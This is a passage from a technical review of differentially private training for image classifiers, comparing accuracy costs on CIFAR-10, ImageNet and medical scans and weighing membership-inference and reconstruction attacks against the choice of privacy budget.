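Larger batches can reduce the accumulated noise. The earlier calculation, in which this noise did not depend on batch size, relies on a rule for the noise multiplier σ that fails for small batches. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization* lists the σ needed for 50,000 records at ε = 4, which is 0.88 for batches of 256 and 2.49 for batches of 4,096. For a fixed number of passes through the data, the accumulated noise is proportional to σ/√B, where B is the batch size. It falls by 29% as batches grow from 256 to 4,096, but by only 4% from 2,048 to 4,096, where the rule nearly holds.

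After all five changes, the network correctly classified 81.5% of its training images, less than two points more than for new images. Non-private networks usually fit nearly all their training images. Noise therefore lowers accuracy mainly by preventing the network from fitting its training data, which also removes most of the generalisation gap that simple attacks exploit.

De and colleagues did not count their search for good training settings toward the privacy budget, so the real ε is somewhat higher than the stated one.

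### Which changes helped on medical images

Mokhtari and colleagues repeated the same sequence at ε = 3, dropping any change that did not help before testing the next. They used networks whose features do not come from the private images. One was a ScatterNet, which detects edges and textures with hand-designed filters. They trained a small convolutional network on top of it with DP-SGD. The table shows the AUC for the medical images and the accuracy for CIFAR-10.

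| Latest change tested | Retinas | X-rays | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 79.2 | 55.2 |
| Best normalisation | 66.4 | 81.0 | 68.3 |
| Larger batches | 66.2 | 81.5 | 66.5 |
| Weight standardisation | 65.8 | 82.1 | 69.0 |
| Repeated augmentation | 65.7 | 81.4 | 69.2 |
| Parameter averaging | 66.7 | 82.2 | 68.1 |

Normalisation was the only change that made a large difference on every dataset. The other four changes together added 0.3 points on retinal images and a little over one point on X-rays.

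Larger batches did not help on the retina images, probably because the dataset is small. Mokhtari and colleagues always trained for 20 passes through the data. With batches of 4,096, that gives about 170 steps for the retinas and 1,100 for the X-rays, and 170 may be too few. When they trained the ScatterNet on the retinas for longer, larger batches did help. Repeated augmentation generally helped on X-rays and hurt on retinas, and the researchers suggest that each kind of image may need its own alterations.

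They conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not transfer to medical images. The type of network also seems to be responsible, judging by the last column of the table. On CIFAR-10 itself, the last four changes added at most 0.9 points to the ScatterNet but 13.4 points to the Wide-ResNet of De and colleagues. A network with fixed features has less left to learn, so techniques that speed up learning help it less. Nobody in this comparison applied the full recipe to a deep network trained from scratch on the medical images, so the recipe may work better on those images than it does in the table.

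### Whether public pretraining hides the cost

Pretraining on public data is the most effective known way to reduce the accuracy loss, and its supporters consider it practical. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that the public data can differ from the private data and can even lack labels. It also notes that privately fine-tuned language models have lost only a modest amount of performance.

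Tramèr and colleagues object that data on the web often shouldn't be treated as public, because people post information for one purpose, or someone else posts it without their knowledge. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that researchers have often fine-tuned privately, could complete a man's phone number because he had once included it in documents for a government report. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 with a very strict ε and call the result private, but the model could still output that number because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records. ImageNet has the same problem, since it includes pictures of children and nudity.

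They also doubt that the usual tests measure private learning. In some of the strongest results, researchers pretrained on JFT, a collection of up to 4 billion images that Google has never released, and treated ImageNet as the private data. De and colleagues reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet this way at ε = 1. Anyone can download ImageNet, so the "private" dataset was easier to get than the "public" one. Another large model reached 85.7% without training on any ImageNet images.

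A third objection is that the best pretrained networks are often too large to run on a phone or laptop. Users must then send their own photographs or messages to a company's servers, so this way of protecting the training data reduces their privacy.

In the main reply, Berrada and colleagues pretrained on large image collections and fine-tuned privately on chest X-rays. Mokhtari and colleagues list Berrada's CheXpert results as 86.3 at ε = 1 and 89.2 at ε = 8, against 93.7 for the best non-private model. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that pretraining can work in specialised fields, but note that Berrada and colleagues did not compare it with private training from scratch.

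The experiments of Mokhtari and colleagues partly fill that gap. Pretraining on ImageNet added only 2 to 4 points on the X-rays but 14 to 23 points on the retinas, even though ImageNet's everyday photographs contain no retinas. It also added 22 points on the retinas without any noise, so most of the benefit there comes from visual features that 35,000 photographs are too few to teach, and much less from reducing the harm from noise. This weakens the claim that pretraining works only when the public data already contains the private classes. It does not answer the objection about consent, which the artificial images of Tang and colleagues address better, though so far with lower accuracy.

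### Whether small groups lose more

The mathematics gives a strong reason to expect accuracy to fall more for rare conditions than for common ones. Suppose that 700 of 35,000 retinal images show the most severe grade of damage. The noise must be large enough to hide any single image, so it is the same size whichever images the network is learning from. But these 700 images can contribute at most a fiftieth as much to the total gradient as the whole dataset can, so the noise is 50 times as large relative to their maximum contribution. If a condition appears in only one image, a network trained at ε = 1 can learn almost nothing from it. Clipping can add to the loss because it tends to reduce the influence of unusual images most.

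The evidence on whether having fewer examples per class increases the accuracy loss is indirect. Hudişteanu and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 8. The two datasets have the same number of training images of the same size, but CIFAR-100 has 500 per class instead of 5,000. The network lost 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 (98.5% to 97.1%) and 6.9 points on CIFAR-100 (90.5% to 83.6%). Having more classes also makes the task harder, so scarcity may not explain the whole difference. Mokhtari and colleagues report a single AUC for each medical dataset, so their results don't show whether rare conditions lost more.

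Lange and colleagues found that classes with few images are more exposed to membership inference, and that differential privacy reduces this extra exposure. The noise that would protect people with a rare condition is also likely to make the model less accurate for them.

### Dimension or too little data

The worst-case theory, in which the loss follows √p/(εn), does not describe the results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 well. The network that De and colleagues trained on ImageNet has about 26 million parameters (p) and 1.27 million training images (n), so √p/n is about 0.004. Their largest CIFAR-10 network has about 9 million parameters and 50,000 images, so √p/n is about 0.06, 15 times as large. Yet at ε = 8 the ImageNet network lost more than 40 points of accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network lost about 14.

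Task difficulty probably explains much of this. A network has to learn 1,000 classes from about 1,300 images each on ImageNet, but only 10 classes from 5,000 images each on CIFAR-10. When the gradients from different images point in many different directions, their average is shorter and the same noise does more harm. This fits the earlier measurements, where the gradient was much weaker relative to the noise on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

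The parameter count matters, but much less than √p suggests. Mokhtari and colleagues also fine-tuned only the last layer, about 3,200 weights, of their pretrained Wide-ResNet.

| Parameters trained | Retinas, no privacy | Retinas, ε = 1 | X-rays, no privacy | X-rays, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, about 3,200 | 73.2 | 67.7 | 75.9 | 75.0 |
| All layers, about 36 million | 83.6 | 69.3 | 87.6 | 78.5 |

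Training all the layers makes the noise vector about 100 times as long. The accuracy loss grows from 5 points to 14 on the retinal images and from 1 to 9 on the X-rays, but the larger model is still more accurate in every column. Hudişteanu and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks can lose less accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, networks with about 6, 22 and 86 million parameters lost 13, 9 and 7 points. Their method updates only the parameters with the largest gradients at each step, which discards much of the noise.

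Small models do better when the privacy budget is strict and there is no pretraining. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, a ScatterNet by Tramèr and Boneh reached 60.3% accuracy, while the best network of De and colleagues reached 56.8%. That network overtook the ScatterNet only at about ε = 3. On the retinal images at ε = 1, the ScatterNet of Mokhtari and colleagues beat the Wide-ResNet trained from scratch by 8 points.

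The first table can be used to estimate the effect of dataset size, because loosening the privacy budget has roughly the same effect as adding data. For a single noisy answer at δ = 10⁻⁵, an exact calculation gives about a sixth as much noise at ε = 8 as at ε = 1, and using six times as many records at ε = 1 would reduce the noise by about the same factor. For the pretrained network on retinal images, moving from ε = 1 to ε = 8 cut the loss from 14.3 points to 2.8. With about 210,000 retinal images, nearly as many as there are X-rays in CheXpert, the loss at ε = 1 would therefore be roughly 3 points. To reduce the noise as much by using a smaller model, a developer would have to cut the parameters 36-fold.

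More data would help less in the other cases. By the same estimate, six times as many X-rays would cut the pretrained network's loss from 9 points to 5. For networks trained from scratch, the loss would fall only from 6.5 to 4.3 points on retinas and from 10.4 to 8.6 on X-rays.

None of these experiments changes the image size alone, so they cannot isolate the effect of the input dimension d on accuracy. The ScatterNet results come closest to showing an effect. Its filters produce 243 numbers for every 4×4 block of a colour image, which is 15,552 for a 32×32 image and 762,048 for a 224×224 one. A linear classifier with five classes then needs about 3.8 million weights for the larger image. Mokhtari and colleagues think this is too many features for the retina dataset, where the linear version lost 10 points at ε = 1. On X-rays of the same size, with six times as many training images, it lost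 1.5 points. Large images therefore reduced accuracy when they enlarged the model and the dataset was small, and a hospital with only 35,000 scans would probably gain more from pretraining or more scans than from shrinking the images.

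## The case that little noise is enough

Some researchers think developers could avoid most of the accuracy loss that image models show at ε = 8 or below. Differential privacy guards against an attacker who knows every other training record and wants only to learn whether one more was included. Real attackers know much less, and patients may care less about whether a hospital used their scan than about whether a stranger can see it. If so, developers could add far less noise than ε = 8 requires.

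### Published attacks under realistic conditions

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, examined 13 influential attacks on classifiers, which their inventors had tested on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They ran no new experiments. They checked the published results against five conditions that, in their view, an attack must meet to threaten anyone:

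1. Membership reveals something sensitive about a person with certainty.
2. The model does not overfit, meaning that its generalisation gap is at most 10 points.
3. The model is good enough to deploy, with accuracy within 5% of the best published result.
4. At least 95% of the records that the attacker flags are members, even when only 10% of the candidates are.
5. The attacker can afford the computing, which mostly means not having to train several extra models.

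No attack met all the conditions on any dataset. Of the 37 combinations with enough information, 10 had a gap of 10 points or less. Of the 50 for which the papers reported accuracy on new records, 12 involved a competitive model. Only seven combinations met both of these conditions. Sixteen of the 61 attacks were reliable by the 95% standard. Eight of the 13 methods needed a lot of computing, including that of Carlini and colleagues, which uses 32 to 256 shadow models.

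The fourth condition takes into account that members may be rare among the candidates, as in the earlier hospital example. For one attack on CIFAR-100, the share of flagged records that are members falls from 98.7% when half the candidates are members to 89% when a tenth are.

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership attacks are a weak threat in practice and do not justify the accuracy lost to differential privacy. They argue that in healthcare even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences. They advise developers to check whether the training data could reveal anything sensitive with certainty, and to train without privacy protection if it could not. They also cite work in which the attack of Carlini and colleagues became much less effective when the developer took steps to prevent overfitting and few of the candidate records were in the training data. In that work, the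 attack flagged different records from one training run to the next.

The review gives good reasons to distrust headline success rates, but it doesn't show that attacks fail against good models. Most of the combinations fail the review's conditions because the models attacked were overfitted or inaccurate, so those tests don't show how the attacks would do against better models. One of the newest attacks, RMIA, identified 2.1% of the members of a CIFAR-10 training set with no false positives, on a network whose gap between training and test accuracy was only 7.5 points. It failed the accuracy condition because the network was right on 92.4% of new images, and a competitive network needed about 94.5%, given the best published result of 99.5%. That threshold is roughly the accuracy De and colleagues' networks reach when trained from scratch without noise.

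The condition on computing is also strict, because it is relative to the developer's effort. If a hospital's classifier takes an hour to train, an attacker can train 64 shadow models on the same machine in less than three days.

Jebreel and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on how good the attacks are. If the training data cover only part of a population, other people may share the attributes the attacker knows, so anyone can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument works for short records, since many people share an age, sex and postcode. It is much weaker for long ones, because nobody else has the same genome or retinal photograph. An attacker who confidently matches such a record to a training set of patients with one disease learns the diagnosis, even if the hospital treated only a few of the country's patients.

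### The most exposed record

An attack that finds few members overall can still be almost certain about some of them. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a procedure that outputs 1 if one particular person is in the data and 0 otherwise, which exposes that person completely. But across the whole dataset, an attacker's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most one over the number of records, so the procedure looks safer as the dataset grows.

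Real training has a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images, and ran Carlini and colleagues' attack on them. Across the whole dataset, the attack identified 4% of the images a network had trained on, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They then calculated both rates for each image separately, using the networks that had trained on it for the detection rate and the rest for the false positive rate. The attack detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the networks that had trained on it, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

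The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. In a hospital's data, the equivalents would probably be misdiagnosed patients and people with rare conditions. Few records are this exposed, since even among the 500 most exposed the average detection rate was 63%. But the safety of other patients does not protect the few who are this exposed.

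### How much an attacker needs to know

To carry out the best attack on a published average, an attacker needs the population's covariance, and usually has to estimate it from reference records, which are other samples from the same population. Haghifam and colleagues calculate how many they need when the developer's noise has the same shape as the data. Here α is again the extra error per coordinate. An attacker who doesn't know the covariance needs at least about

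$$n+n^2\alpha^2$$

reference records. The formula is the same as the one for the dimension at which a fully informed attacker begins to succeed, but longer records do not reduce the number of reference records.

The proof uses populations that vary enormously in some hidden directions. Chance differences in those directions hide the clues in the others, so the attacker has to find the hidden directions and discount them. Each reference record reveals at most one new direction, so an attacker with too few records misses some.

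Suppose a developer averages 10,000 records. If the noise equals the sampling error (α = 0.01), the attacker needs about 20,000 reference records, ignoring constants. With α = 0.1, the attacker needs about a million. An attacker who knows the covariance needs only about 1/α² records to estimate the mean, which is 100 when α = 0.1.

Haghifam and colleagues point out that current attacks cannot benefit from a million reference records. An attacker with shadow models typically uses about 2n records to set the threshold above which a record's score marks it as a member. The way the score is computed does not depend on the population, so about n records work as well as full knowledge of the population. An attacker who also adapted the score to the population could succeed where the usual attacks fail.

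A developer who adds noise, runs a standard attack and finds no leakage may have missed what a better-informed attacker could find, so low success rates in published tests are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. But an attacker needs the reference records to exploit that leakage, and nobody outside a hospital is likely to have a million scans of patients with the same rare disease from the same type of machine. For such data, moderate noise may protect people much better than calculations for a fully informed attacker suggest.

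Ordinary photographs are less safe, since the web contains billions that an attacker can use as reference data. The attacker can also start from wave patterns, the same shortcut that helps developers shape their noise, and should then need far fewer records than to learn every correlation. Since a developer cannot recall a released model, the noise must also protect against attacks using reference data that becomes available later.

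The theorem covers averages, and no one has proved a similar one for neural networks. It also shows only that no single attack works on every such population with few reference records, so an attack designed for one known population might need fewer.

### Why a whole record is harder to recover than its membership

Another argument for using little noise is that membership, meaning whether a record was in the training data, is very little information. In *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) calculate how large the privacy budget can be before an attacker can reconstruct a record. They measure the budget by ρ, the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. For a single answer with Gaussian noise, ρ is half the square of the ratio of the sensitivity to the noise's standard deviation, so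 halving the noise quadruples ρ. A budget of ρ ≈ 1.05 guarantees ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Membership attacks become possible once ρ passes about 1. Suppose the attacker knows every other record and must decide which of two candidates is the remaining record. If swapping the candidates changes the answer by as much as the sensitivity allows, the attacker's best advantage is 2Φ(√(ρ/2)) − 1, which is 6% at ρ = 0.01, 52% at ρ = 1 and 97% at ρ = 10.

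Reconstruction takes much more information. The proof has three steps:

1. If a procedure has budget ρ, its output reveals at most ρ nats about any one record, even to an attacker who knows all the others. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.
2. Describing a record takes information in proportion to its length. Suppose the record has d independent coordinates that follow a bell curve, and let D be the squared error of a reconstruction as a share of the error from guessing the average. Reaching D takes at least (d/2) ln(1/D) nats.
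3. The attacker cannot use more information than the output contains, so (d/2) ln(1/D) is at most ρ.

Rearranging gives

$$D\;\ge\;e^{-2\rho/d}$$

The table applies this to a 64×64 colour image, where d is 12,288, as if its values were independent. The ε column uses the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Budget ρ | ε | Best membership advantage | Smallest possible reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
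| 0.01 | 0.7 | 6% | 100% |
| 1.05 | 8 | 53% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 31 | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 100% | 85% |
| 12,288 | 13,000 | 100% | 14% |
| 50,000 | 51,500 | 100% | 0.03% |

High dimension helps defend against reconstruction. A longer record gives a membership attacker more clues, but it also gives a reconstruction attacker more to find out. The lower bound holds for every attack on every procedure with budget ρ. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove a version for other kinds of data, in which the record's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its content is beforehand, determines how much information an attacker needs.

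They also show that reconstruction becomes possible when ρ is well above d, but only for linear regression with noise added to the finished parameters. In an ordinary fit, the gradients of all the records and of the weight penalty sum to zero. An attacker who knows every record but one can therefore add up the known gradients to get a multiple of the missing record. The noise blurs this result, but with suitable training settings the relative error is at most about a constant times d/ρ. The attacker may recover the negative of an image instead of the image, but has only those two versions to check.

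To test the prediction on photographs, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues trained private linear models to tell elephants from pandas in 2,160 ImageNet pictures. They shrank the pictures to six sizes, from 2×2 (d = 12) to 64×64 (d = 12,288), and attacked one picture at a time, knowing all the others. At every size, attacks went from failing to succeeding where ρ was about equal to d, and the curves of error against ρ/d nearly coincided. The experiment was small, with six attacks per setting, but the effect of image size matched the prediction.

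### Very large budgets in practice

If reconstruction is the main worry, a developer can use budgets far larger than ε = 8 and lose little accuracy. Aerni and colleagues compared DP-SGD with five defences that offer no formal guarantee, and found that DP-SGD with such large budgets can also be the best practical protection against membership attacks. One of the five, HAMP, randomises the model's confidence scores but keeps the classes in the same order. Another, SELENA, trains several networks on overlapping parts of the data. For each record, a final network then learns to copy the answers of the networks that did not train on it.

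Aerni and colleagues planted 500 unusual images, such as mislabelled ones, in CIFAR-10. They trained 64 networks with each defence, putting each planted image in the training data of half of them. They then adapted the attack to each defence and counted how many planted images it found. The five defences leaked about ten times as much as earlier tests had indicated. DP-SGD leaked less than any of them at similar accuracy, and every method classified at least 88% of new images correctly.

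To reach that accuracy, they set the noise so low that the formal guarantee was meaningless. They note that very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 currently requires settings for which ε can exceed 10⁸. Like the purpose-built defences, DP-SGD then had no useful guarantee, but it worked better than they did. According to Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, Edwige Cyffers similarly argued in 2025 that developers should not reject large privacy budgets in favour of methods with no formal guarantee at all.

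Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) studied the reconstruction of medical training images in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*. They trained networks from scratch on 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images with 165 diagnostic classes, on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and on 131 CT scans in which the network had to outline the liver and any tumours. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100 (perfect), and random guessing scores 0 on the first two tasks.

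| Task | Moderate budget | Very large budget | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 diagnostic classes | 70.0 (ε = 32) | 70.8 (ε = 10¹²) | 71.8 |
| Skin lesions | 42.8 (ε = 20) | 52.0 (ε = 10⁹) | 51.7 |
| Outlining the liver | 79.1 (ε = 20) | 91.2 (ε = 10⁹) | 91.6 |
| Outlining tumours | 5.6 (ε = 20) | 29.7 (ε = 10⁹) | 28.4 |

With very large privacy budgets, the networks did about as well as those trained without noise. The moderate budgets ruined performance on the tumour task, which had very little data.

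Ziller and colleagues then simulated a strong attacker, a dishonest server that coordinates training across several hospitals. The server chooses the network's design and requests the gradient of one image at a time. Without noise, the attacker recovered essentially every image. With noise, it recovered none at any budget in the table, where an image counts as recovered if it scores above 80% on a standard measure of image similarity. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. They also warn that the result does not make every budget safe, since future attacks may do better. At ε = 10⁹, the theoretical limit on a worst-case attacker's success is 100%.

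The reconstruction theory also suggests that this attack should fail, even with a budget as large as 10⁹ or 10¹², because ε limits what the whole training run can reveal, while the attacker worked from individual gradients. At ε = 10¹², the noise on a gradient had a standard deviation of 0.054 times the clipping length. By the formula for Gaussian noise, one such gradient has a ρ of a few hundred, far less than the number of pixels in a scan. An attacker who could combine all the gradients from the same image and average out some of the noise might do better.

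### When the secret is small

None of this protects people who need to keep their presence in the training data secret. At ρ = 10, the best attacker identifies members almost perfectly, although reconstructing a 64×64 image is impossible. Ziller and colleagues accept that such cases need stricter privacy budgets, but they doubt the cases matter much, since an attacker who already has a patient's image has little reason to attack the model. However, an attacker who has only a photograph of a patient's face usually doesn't know the diagnosis, which membership could reveal.

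Many private details reveal more than membership but less than a complete image. An attacker who knows everything in a patient's file except one yes/no answer is missing at most 0.7 nats, however long the file is, so a budget of ρ = 10 does not guarantee that the answer stays hidden. The threshold at ρ ≈ d protects only people whose records are almost entirely unknown to the attacker and who mind only if the attacker recovers most of the content.

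The data may also vary in far fewer than d directions. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that if the data lie in s directions and the attacker knows which, the threshold falls from ρ ≈ d to ρ ≈ s. If s were 50, for example, the threshold would be at about ε = 100, however many pixels the images had. They tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks. The attacker estimated the s strongest directions from the other pictures, then reconstructed only the part of the target picture in those directions. The error again depended on ρ/s. With only 10 directions, the error stopped falling at large budgets because 10 directions cannot describe a whole picture.

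Real photographs have no exact s, but the same reasoning applies. Under the earlier rough model, in which the variance in direction j is 1/j, standard information theory shows that no attack could halve the squared error on a 64×64 image unless ρ is at least about 110. If all 12,288 directions varied equally, that threshold would be about 4,300. A developer who chose a budget by counting pixels could therefore set it about 40 times too high, and the broad shapes in the picture, which are often enough to recognise a face, would leak first. Identity cards of one type should have an even smaller effective dimension.

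### Turning membership tests into reconstruction

The gap between the two thresholds also shrinks when the attacker has a list of possible records. Levi and Dagan prove that an accurate enough membership test then becomes a reconstruction attack, because the attacker can run the test on every record in the list and keep those that pass. Their theorem has demanding conditions:

1. The attacker designs the data distribution, may tailor it to the learning algorithm, and knows the parameter that generated it.
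2. The training records come from a list of about n²/η candidates that the attacker has, where η is the acceptable chance of failure.
3. The test's false positive rate is at most about η²/n², so that testing the whole list is unlikely to produce even one false positive.

If the test catches a share q of the n training records, the attacker expects to recover about qn of them, and the output almost certainly contains nothing else. With 10,000 training records and a 1% chance of failure, the list has 10 billion entries, so the false positive rate must be about one in a trillion. The lowest false positive rate at which Carlini and colleagues tested their attack was one in 100,000.

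An attacker cannot test every candidate when the list is astronomically long, such as a list of all possible images. For averages and similar problems, Levi and Dagan avoid this by designing records that an attacker can decode. They sort the possible records into categories. Within a category, some coordinates are fixed, and the others form about d^(1/4) blocks, with all coordinates in a block sharing the same sign. The attacker adds up the published numbers across each block to find its sign, assembles one candidate per category, and runs the membership test on it. This recovers a constant fraction of the training records from any learner that is accurate on every distribution and uses about as few records as the task allows.

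The required dimension grows with n⁸, where n is the number of training records. For only 100 records, that is about 10¹⁶ numbers per record, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a particular model trained on real images is vulnerable.

These records are long but contain little information. With d = 10¹⁶, a record in a given category has about 10,000 free signs, each repeated across roughly 10¹² coordinates, and the attacker uses this repetition to average out the error. The effective dimension of these records is a tiny fraction of d, so the result is compatible with the threshold at ρ ≈ s. But it contradicts the idea that high dimension always makes reconstruction much harder than membership inference.

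Outside the theorem, attackers often already have a list of candidates and don't need to design one. A company with face photographs of a million people, or a genealogy service with their genomes, could test each one against a clinic's model. Every confident match would give it a name and a complete record, and reveal that the person was a patient. Protecting those patients requires the privacy budget for membership, with ρ well below 1.
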